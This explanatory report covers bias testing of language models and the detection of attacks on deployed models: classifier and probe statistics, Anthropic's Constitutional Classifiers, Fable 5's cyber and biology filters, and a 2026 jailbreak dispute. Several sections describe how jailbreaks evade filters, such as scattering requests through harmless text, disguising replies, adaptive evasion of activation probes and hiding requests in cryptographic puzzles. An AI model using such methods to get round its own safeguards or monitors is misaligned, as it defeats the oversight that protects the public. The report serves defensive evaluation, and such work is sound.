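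Treating groups of people equally is sometimes wrong. For example, a doctor should take a patient's age into account. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders compared answers to paired medical questions. They thought that 91 percent should not have differed, and they found bias in 26 percent. Counting every difference as bias would therefore have included some that were medically appropriate. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* offers a more systematic approach, with about 2,500 pairs labelled by whether the demographic detail should affect a correct answer. Domain experts helped write the labelling policy. Such labels belong in the test plan, written before testers see the replies, because a difference is easier to excuse afterwards.

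Some pairs should differ only in an irrelevant detail. Two first names may suggest different ages or social classes as well as different ethnic groups, so the tester should use several names per group and compare names within each group. If swapping names within a group changes the approval rate by six percentage points, a seven-point gap between groups is weak evidence of ethnic bias.

### A judge with biases of its own

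A program can count brand names without a judge, although a simple name search also counts replies that warn against the brand. Deciding whether a reply is condescending or stereotyped requires a judge. If the judge makes more mistakes about one group than another, its errors can create an apparent difference between the groups that isn't in the tested model's replies.

Cantini and colleagues compared five candidate judges on 800 replies with known labels. DeepSeek V3 did best, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but it still mislabelled 13 percent of the replies. The researchers wrote these replies themselves, partly from set phrases, so real replies are probably harder to judge. DeepSeek V3 was also one of the ten models under test, so it could have favoured its own replies. Its below-average score is evidence against strong favouritism, but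 the researchers acknowledge the risk and suggest using several judges.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, recommends checking judges for fairness before using them on a large scale, and describes a benchmark on which even powerful models erred more than half the time. To check the judge for a paired test, the tester takes one finished reply, changes only the group it mentions and has the judge score both versions. Any consistent gap between the scores is due to the judge. Where the wording allows, removing mentions of the group from every reply before judging avoids the problem.

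Human graders aren't a perfect standard either, and those in the palliative care study differed significantly in how often they saw bias. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) argues that members of stereotyped groups should take part in such tests, partly because people are better than software at finding stereotypes that depend on context. That is a good reason to include members of these groups among the labellers and to report disagreements instead of averaging them.

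### Many groups and false findings

A test at the 5 percent significance level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when the model is unbiased. Ten groups make 45 pairs, so a tester who compares them all should expect about two false alarms even if the model treats every group alike.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 45 comparisons, each must be significant at about the 0.1 percent level, and telling a 50 percent rate from a 60 percent rate then takes about 825 replies per version instead of 385. Comparing each group with the average of all groups reduces the comparisons from 45 to ten and often fits the tester's question better.

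Lin and colleagues used the milder Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among everything reported as a finding. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 · k / m,

and reports the first k results. Suppose ten comparisons give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.03, with the other five above 0.1. The fourth is below its limit of 0.02 and the fifth is above its limit of 0.025, so four results count as findings. Bonferroni's rule would accept only the first two. The milder rule suits a broad search for problems, and the stricter one suits a public accusation that a product discriminates.

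After either correction, the tester should sample new replies for every group that stands out. The largest difference in a long list is usually due partly to luck, so it tends to shrink when measured again.

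## Detecting attacks on a model in use

Before release, testers choose the requests and can repeat them as often as they like. After release, the model's operator has to find a few attacks among millions of ordinary requests, often quickly enough to stop a reply halfway through. Spam filters have a similar job, but a message is always either spam or legitimate, whereas a prompt to a language model has no fixed label because the reply is random.

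### What random replies change

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 98 times out of 100 and answers it the other two times. An operator who flags every such request raises 98 alarms about conversations in which the user got no help. Those alarms may still be useful, since someone who makes the same request 100 times is probably serious about it. If the operator wants to flag only harmful outcomes, a filter that reads only the prompt cannot do so correctly, because the same prompt can lead to a refusal or an answer.

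Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a model that used tools to carry out tasks and sometimes obeyed instructions planted in its data. Gao ran each test case ten times, and a single case could include both safe and unsafe attempts, so one label for the whole case could be wrong for some of them. One solution is to label smaller units. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, split conversations into chunks, such as one request, one action or one explanation, and labelled each chunk separately. If the model refuses a harmful request, the request is labelled harmful and the refusal harmless.

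Randomness in a model's replies also makes user reports hard to check. If a prompt draws a harmful reply 2 percent of the time, an operator who resends it 30 times has a 55 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may close the report as a mistake. A clean replay after a repair is also weak evidence that the repair worked. By the rule of three over n, the operator needs about 150 clean replies before concluding that the failure rate has dropped below 2 percent. It is safer to save the original reply, along with the system prompt and model version, and judge the report from that record.

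A list of known harmful replies will match almost nothing, because a model words its answer differently each time it is asked the same question. Fingerprints of known messages, which spam fighters could use, are therefore little help here. The detector has to recognise meaning, and the best tools for that are themselves language models, whose verdicts can vary, as Monteuuis and colleagues found with Llama Guard. An attacker who resends a request may then get a new verdict from the detector as well as a new reply from the model.

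### Rare attacks and many false alarms

The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful. Suppose it is 1 request in 10,000, and a detector catches 95 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless ones. In a million requests, the detector would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than one in 50 flags would be correct. If staff spent five minutes on each flag, they would work about 425 hours to find the 95 harmful requests.

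A better catch rate hardly helps, since even a perfect one would add only five real flags. The false-alarm rate matters far more:

| Harmless requests flagged | False flags per million requests | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 2% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

Few detectors achieve the results in the table's bottom rows on their own, so operators often add a second check that examines only what the first has flagged. If the second check keeps 95 percent of the real flags and 1 percent of the false ones, about 90 real and 50 false flags remain. Nearly two in three flags are then correct, but the system misses five more attacks. This calculation assumes that the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes.

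False alarms also accumulate over a long conversation. Gao calculates that a 5 percent false-alarm rate per check gives a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks, though the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 50 percent because checks on one conversation are rarely independent. An operator should therefore measure false alarms per conversation or per task, because each one interrupts a conversation or task.

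Published scores often hide how a detector performs at the thresholds an operator would use. Many papers report the AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random harmful example a higher score than a random harmless one. One of Gao's detectors had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5 percent of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Two other detectors, with thresholds set for 10 percent false alarms, produced 19 and 20 percent in the test. The agent ran on a small open model and 38 cases are few, so the exact numbers matter less than the reason for them. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would be impractical for any operator.

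Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of data. By the same rule of three over n, an operator needs about 60 independent harmless cases to be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5 percent, and about 6,000 for 0.05 percent. One of Gao's experiments had only 23, so the procedure set no threshold.

### Where to look

An operator can look for attacks in four places, and each has its own blind spots.

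| Place | What it can reveal | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Openly harmful requests and familiar disguises, before the model writes anything | Requests scattered through harmless-looking text; whether the model would have refused | One extra reading of each prompt |
| The reply as the model writes it | Harmful content on its way to the user | Replies that make sense only together with the prompt; anything sent before the alarm | Repeated checks and some delay |
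| Internal activations | Signs of harm in the prompt, the reasoning and the reply | Attacks that change the signal the detector relies on | Little computation, but access to the model's internals and a new detector for each model |
| Account history | Repeated attempts, and projects split into harmless-looking questions | Attackers with many accounts; often the first success | Stored data, loss of privacy and staff time |

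Detectors that work on activations are usually probes, small classifiers that reuse numbers the main model has already computed. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes often detect trouble earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that process text. One likely reason is that probes can use the model's harm signal directly, which Zhao and colleagues found can survive some jailbreaks that suppress the model's refusal signal.

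Of the four, only account history covers separate conversations. For Claude Fable 5 and comparable models, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false alarms. An operator can escalate its response to an account in steps. Anthropic lists warnings, throttling, limits, suspension and termination, and adds that a block alone does not show that a user broke the rules.

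### How repetition helps the defender

Repeated tries help an attacker, but every try is also a chance for the operator to notice. If a filter misses each harmful reply independently with probability q, the average number of flags before the first miss is

(1 − q) / q.

A filter that catches 95 percent of harmful replies raises 19 flags, on average, before it misses one. A filter that catches 99 percent raises 99. The number varies widely between attackers. With the 95 percent filter, 5 percent of attackers succeed without raising a flag, and half succeed after 13 flags or fewer.

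The model's own refusals slow the attacker down but don't change this average. If the model gives a harmful reply to one request in ten, the attacker needs about 200 requests instead of 20 and still sets off 19 flags on the reply filter. An attacker who needs ten separate harmful answers for a larger project would set off about 190 on average. A prompt filter would add more flags.

An operator can use these numbers to decide when to suspend an account. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 0.05 percent of harmless requests and an ordinary user sends 1,000 a month. That user gets one flag every two months on average. If false alarms are random, about 170 users in a million will reach five flags in a month. Suspending accounts at five flags would stop 77 percent of attackers before their first success.

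This rule's weakness is that some users trigger more false alarms than others. A toxicologist or a security tester may set off the filter all day through ordinary work, so five flags should lead to a review, not an automatic ban.

The 19 flags also depend on the filter's errors being independent. If a filter always catches 95 percent of disguises and never catches the other 5 percent, an attacker who finds a disguise that works can reuse it indefinitely without being flagged. Other attackers can use it too, without setting off the flags that the first one did. An attacker can also defeat the rule by spreading 20 tries across 20 accounts. Each account then gets at most one flag, which looks like an ordinary false alarm unless the operator can connect the accounts, for example because they send nearly identical text.

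### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more about its filters than most developers have. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to block universal jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for which content to permit, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and which to restrict, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes example requests and replies of both kinds. Software then varies these through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, and the results are used to train the classifiers. If the threat changes, the company can edit the rules and generate new training data.

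The 2025 system had one classifier for prompts and another for replies. At each token, the reply classifier estimated from the text so far how likely the complete reply was to be harmful, and the software cut the reply off if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded by a classifier and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a problem. A test should therefore cover the software around a classifier as well as the classifier itself.

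The prototype refused far more requests than later versions. For the next version, Sharma and colleagues used smaller classifiers and tested them automatically on held-out jailbreaks. The guarded model refused more than 95 percent of these, compared with 14 percent without the classifiers. Refusals in real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7 percent more computation. The hours of testing were spent on the prototype, not on this version with its small rise in refusals, although people often cite the two figures together.

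*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers scattered a request through harmless material so that the prompt classifier missed it, or had the model disguise its reply so that it looked harmless when read without the prompt. Both methods also made the model less capable. Under two such attacks, Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74 percent to 49 and 32 percent. The gap between the two lower scores suggests, though, that attackers could find disguises that reduce performance less.

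Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. This made attacks harder but took 50 percent more compute, so they added a first screen that needs less compute. In the final system, this screen is a probe on the main model's activations, which passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then judges those exchanges by a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores.

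| System | Computation (first row = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

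A jailbreak counted as "serious" here if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight.

The amount of computation clearly fell, because a probe needs far less than a separate language model. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. The gain in security is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but would yield one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The last two systems are statistically indistinguishable. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks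 for the system in the third row, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Combining a probe with a classifier also helps reduce shared mistakes. On about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, the scores of a probe and a classifier agreed less closely than the scores of two classifiers, although all were trained on similar data. Together, the probe and classifier missed fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than the two classifiers did together.

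A refusal rate of 0.05 percent means 500 refusals per million requests. If 1 in 10,000 requests is an attack, at most 100 of those refusals could be justified. That is probably acceptable for a narrow subject such as weapons, where few honest users make requests that resemble attacks.

### A detector built on activations

Cybersecurity is harder because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built the Iris Cyber Probe (November 2026) to monitor the company's model Beam for help with cyberattacks. The probe is a small network of about 350,000 parameters. It processes Beam's activations at every token and keeps a running summary, so its score for one token also reflects earlier messages. They trained it on more than a million chunks of conversation from automated attacks, real use and outside suppliers. A language model labelled each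 chunk by working through a fixed series of policy questions.

The researchers set the alarm threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5 percent of harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, the probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful chunks and flagged 5.4 percent of harmless conversations. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text of each chunk, caught 72.7 percent of harmful chunks.

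This comparison favours the probe, which was trained on the same kind of data as the test, while Kimi K3 was given only written instructions. On single requests outside a longer task, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates. The labelling procedure also left out any chunk whose status was unclear, so the test omitted many of the cases a real operator would find hardest.

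On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, the probe flagged 0.56 percent. At that rate, if one session in 10,000 is harmful, a million sessions would produce about 5,600 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones. The probe is therefore good enough for a first screen but not for blocking people outright.

The probe's main advantage is speed. When it ran on an additional graphics processor, Beam's output fell by 0.6 percent with 64 simultaneous users. When it shared a processor with Beam, output fell by 4.8 percent and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The software held back each token until the probe had scored it, so an alarm could stop a reply before the user saw the harmful part.

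Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already beaten Beam's other safeguards. An automated attacker had succeeded in 8.27 percent of its attempts. Stopping every attack that the probe flagged by the end of the reply would have reduced that rate to 0.56 percent, but 16 of the 88 harmful goals would still have had at least one successful attack that the probe missed.

The attacker in that replay never received any feedback from the probe, so the result doesn't show how the probe would do against someone who studies it. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that attackers with full knowledge of several earlier activation detectors could evade them almost completely. Their own detector compares a prompt with a bank of harmless ones and tracks how its nearest neighbours change from layer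 to layer. It caught 95 percent of jailbreaks against Llama 2, with 5 percent false alarms. When the attackers knew the method, it caught 85 percent of jailbreaks against Vicuna. These results are encouraging, but both models are small and date from 2023, so they don't show how well the detector would work on a current product.

### Fable 5's classifiers

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it accepted many false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), a probe screens all traffic for cyber misuse and passes suspicious exchanges to a language-model classifier, much as in Cunningham and colleagues' system. When the classifiers block a request, most interfaces send it to a less capable Claude model and tell the user. On those interfaces, a user who triggers a false alarm gets a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal, which makes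 a stricter threshold easier to tolerate.

The classifiers sort cyber requests so that the system can "allow, monitor or block" them, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, puts it. Anthropic describes four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
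| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large share |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Monitoring takes place offline. Anthropic's staff and software review patterns of use and can act against an account later, so the company can still respond to requests that the classifiers let through.

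Anthropic deliberately blocks some low-risk requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers with a "safety margin", so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Some jailbreaks therefore only get through requests that fall within this margin, which are probably harmless anyway. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. After the events of June 2026, it added another classifier, which flags harmless coding even more often.

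At launch, the safeguards sent at least one request to the weaker model in just under 5 percent of sessions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05 percent of requests in the earlier weapons system, since a session may contain many requests and Fable 5's filters cover far more subjects. Users still noticed the filters, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* called them almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, giving the question "What is protein?" as an example.

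Anthropic got considerable protection in return. Its automated attacker completed 5 percent of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57 percent on Claude Opus 4.8 and 73 percent on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. A public bounty programme drew about 100,000 attempts, representing roughly 1,000 hours of work, and produced two jailbreaks for single tasks but no universal one. However, participants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar filters rather than Fable 5, and they could not fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block.

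The UK AI Security Institute had more success against Fable 5's own safeguards. Within hours it found a jailbreak for single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days it could sometimes get the model through several steps of a cyberattack, but not reliably through a whole one.

In long tasks, it also matters how early a filter flags an attack. On a benchmark of software exploits, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99 percent), but only after 27 turns on average. The catch rate doesn't measure what the model had already done before the alarm.

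The text of a request often doesn't show whether the sender has permission to test a system, so for some users the best remedy is to know who they are. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes a programme for those models in which approved organisations can do dual-use security work. They must let Anthropic retain their data, and prohibited uses stay blocked. Anthropic says approved users may still be blocked on legitimate work. It has also relaxed the rules themselves, and says that Fable 5.1, a later version, allows some searching for vulnerabilities.

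#### Narrowing the biology filter

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could outperform experts on some tasks, and that harmless and harmful biology can look alike. Making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could tell such cases apart, and waiting for one would have delayed the model by weeks or months for people who wanted it for other work.

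Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, with advice from internal and external experts. It generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. The August 2026 update cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork should now mostly get through. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remains of little use for professional drug research.

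An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, improving the classifier or redefining what it should block. Raising the threshold alone would also let more attacks through. Anthropic improved the classifier and redefined what it should block, and says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. The 85 percent figure counts requests that the filter no longer diverts, but does not measure accuracy. Measuring how much, if at all, the change weakened security would require comparing the catch rates of the old and new classifiers on the same attacks.

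### Can filtering ever be complete?

Mathematical results give reason to doubt that better engineering can eliminate missed attacks, though it may keep improving these numbers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models no efficient prompt filter can work. Its main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that seals a message quickly but takes a set amount of computation to open, whatever method is used.

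Ordinary text contains many random choices, such as which of several suitable words comes next. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle and let the puzzle's digits determine those choices, so that the text looks normal. A model built for the purpose recovers the choices, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time. If such puzzles are as secure as cryptographers believe, the filter can't distinguish this text from innocent text, so it has to block both or let both through.

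Two further theorems allow the filter any practical amount of computation but assume the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key. A theorem about replies shows that for any model there is another whose harmful output no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's output, even if the filter uses more computation than the model.

Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways. The theorems show that such models can exist, but not that Claude or GPT is one of them. The researchers respond that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, and cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum users in 2016. In a more ordinary version of the problem, a strong model can understand some disguises that a filter that uses less compute can't. Wei and colleagues described this gap in coverage in 2023.

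The theorem about replies depends on harm being hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers, and accept that a filter is easy to build where harm is easy to judge. Instructions for a weapon are easier to judge, because a person has to be able to follow them. The results also cover only filters outside the model, so they don't rule out probes that use the model's own activations. A probe can draw on whatever the model has decoded from disguised text, although Zhang and colleagues show that it can fail for other reasons.

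Developers generally don't claim that their filters are complete. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to detect and stop before anyone uses them on a large scale. This is a reasonable reply to the theorems, which show that a gap can exist but not how much effort it takes to find one in a real product. An incomplete filter can still be worth having, as spam filters are.

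How difficult an attack must be to deter someone depends on who they are. Anthropic expects Fable 5's cyber filters to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts. A criminal who could get nearly the same help from a weaker model will probably not spend that long, especially if the operator keeps closing accounts and repairing the gaps. A government weapons programme can easily devote a few days of expert time to an attack, and Anthropic cites such programmes as a reason for its strict biology filters. The added difficulty protects people only if the operator also notices a successful attack in time. Large-scale misuse leaves many traces, but an attacker who needs only one dangerous answer and gets it on an early try may leave none.

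## Rating how serious a bypass is

When someone gets past a model's safeguards, the operator has to decide whether to fix the problem in the next update, patch it the same night or take the model offline. The US government and Anthropic disagreed about this in June 2026, after a bypass of Claude Fable 5, and the public lost access to the model for almost three weeks. Much of their dispute was about facts that a tester can measure.

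### From one bad reply to a finding

A single harmful reply may be a fluke, so the tester saves it with the exact input, system prompt and model version, then sends the same input in new conversations. If 5 of 50 attempts succeed, the estimated success rate is 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 22 percent. If none succeeds, the bypass may still be real, since one that works 2 percent of the time has about a 36 percent chance of failing 50 times in a row.

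The tester also needs to know how wide a range of forbidden tasks the technique unblocks. One way to find out is to fix a list of such tasks in advance and try the technique on all of them. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor one unblocks only requests that the filters block as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

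Raters then have to compare the output with what an attacker could get anyway from a search engine, a vulnerability scanner or a weaker model. This comparison should cover reliability. If one model finds a software flaw in nine runs out of ten and another in one out of ten, both can find it, but a user of the second may have to check nine useless reports first.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government itself reproduce each reported attack and its variants, and test them on other developers' models, before deciding how to respond. No such process existed in June.

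### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards were therefore most of what kept the public from using the full capabilities of a model that Anthropic describes as better than all but the most skilled experts at finding and exploiting software flaws.

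Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated an exploit. After learning of their report, the government sent Anthropic an export-control order on June 12 that barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

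#### What each side argued

Officials believed the bypass gave the public the abilities Anthropic had promised to hold back. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which relies largely on unnamed officials, reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. A senior official said the company did not take the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. If the officials were right about the abilities, there was a case for acting before the investigation was finished, because criminals can use a public model within hours.

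Anthropic thought the bypass was trivial. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, calls the bypass narrow and compares it to an ordinary request to review and repair existing code. It also says the vulnerabilities were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models without any bypass. By June 30, Anthropic had reported tests in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

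These tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little, but weaker evidence about the technique, which might have done more on harder targets. Checking that would require applying the technique to tasks that weaker models fail. *Redeploying Fable 5* gives no results from such a test, although it states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. The phrase "could identify" also does not specify how often each model succeeded. Anthropic's description of the output as routine defensive work fits the search for flaws better than the exploit code, because the company's own rules class exploit development as a high-risk use that Fable 5 should block.

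Anthropic counts the method in the Amazon paper as a minor jailbreak. It showed the paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, and she went further, writing "It's not a jailbreak," according to Ma (2026), in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*. She called the method "Defense Oriented Prompting" and said it gave defenders abilities they need. The method was a jailbreak if the term covers any prompt that gets round the owner's restrictions, because Fable 5's filters should have stopped it. But her argument still matters for rating severity, because an output that helps defenders at least as much as attackers is a poor reason to withdraw a product.

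#### What stayed secret

The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out at the time. The article identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. The Commerce Department regularly uses that law to send companies private letters about dealings with particular foreign parties, but the article calls an order this broad unprecedented.

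Amazon said it does not share details of its discussions with governments. Most of what outsiders know about its report therefore comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in a low rating, and from an expert to whom Anthropic showed the report. The claim that the bypass gave access to the model's full abilities comes from unnamed officials. Neither account is enough for an outsider to settle the matter, though Anthropic's is more specific and easier to check.

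### What a 99 percent block rate leaves open

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that whatever gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. But the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) likewise attributes both the block rate and CAISI's opinion to Anthropic.

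CAISI's praise for the safeguards presumably means that serious attacks took unusual effort. It can't mean that nobody could bypass them, because Amazon's researchers already had.

The block rate describes one technique that the company already knew about. The rate for variants of that technique is unknown and may be lower than for the examples used to develop the classifier. To measure that rate, a tester would build variants that the classifier's developers had never seen. The UK AI Security Institute expected such variants to appear after OpenAI patched GPT-5.6.

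Even the known technique will eventually get past a filter that misses 1 percent of attempts, though the attacker would set off an average of about 99 flags first. If the misses are concentrated in one kind of code, an attacker who works on that kind may get through nearly every time.

Anthropic does not give the number of attempts. A tester needs about 300 attempts, all blocked, to be 95 percent confident that the block rate is above 99 percent. Anthropic also does not say how many more harmless requests the classifier flags, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from better recognition and how much from stricter blocking.

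### A scale for severity

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed measure of severity. In early July it published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

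Anthropic bases the level on four criteria:

| Criterion | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with existing tools, including other public models | The output matches a domain expert's work, or greatly speeds experts up, and misuse would do severe damage |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
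| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different kinds of expertise, the first in hacking and the second in using language models. A technique can require a lot of skill at prompting and still produce nothing a hacker doesn't already have.

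The four scores are added. This makes sense if risk is roughly a product, since a technique that helps twice as much and reaches twice as many attackers is about four times as dangerous. Then

log(risk) ≈ log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(reach),

and each score stands in for one logarithm. The same reasoning explains a special rule in the draft. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, because a product with a zero in it is zero however large the other factors are.

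Assessors may raise the level above the one set by the total, but not lower it. They might raise it, for instance, if one output is dangerous enough by itself, if no repair is likely soon, or if the bypass is worse when combined with others that remain open. A previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software could justify a high level even if the technique that found it was narrow and unreliable.

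Anthropic illustrates the criteria with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

#### Applying it to Fable 5

The two accounts of the June bypass lead to very different levels.

| Criterion | If Anthropic is right | If the officials are right |
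|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, since other public models gave the same output | High, since the public gained the abilities of Mythos 5 |
| Breadth | Narrow | Wide |
| Ease of weaponization | Probably high, since the request resembled ordinary code review | Probably high |
| Discoverability | Low while the report was confidential, higher once the press described it | The same |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | High or critical |

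The rating depends almost entirely on capability gain, and Anthropic's published evidence supports the left-hand column. But the rating is most sensitive to the difference between no gain and a slight one, which is also the hardest to measure. If Fable 5 found the flaws somewhat faster or more reliably than the comparison models, the gain would be slight instead of nil. Scoring would then continue, and a technique that anyone could use would score high for ease. Testers should therefore report success rates for the jailbroken model and each comparison model, since saying only that they could all do the task might hide the difference that decides the level.

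### Objections to the scale, and its uptake

Capability gain is measured against other tools, so a bypass's severity rating can fall even as the world becomes more dangerous. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, every jailbreak of the better-guarded model scores close to zero, because attackers can use the competitor's model instead. This is a reasonable way to decide which bug to fix first, but it is a bad measure of total risk, and it gives each developer a reason to deflect blame onto the least careful one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's July comparison of safeguards, describes frontier AI in its subtitle as "only as safe as its weakest model".

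The baseline also moves for better reasons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) before the Fable dispute. The paper notes that an ability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. Any rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

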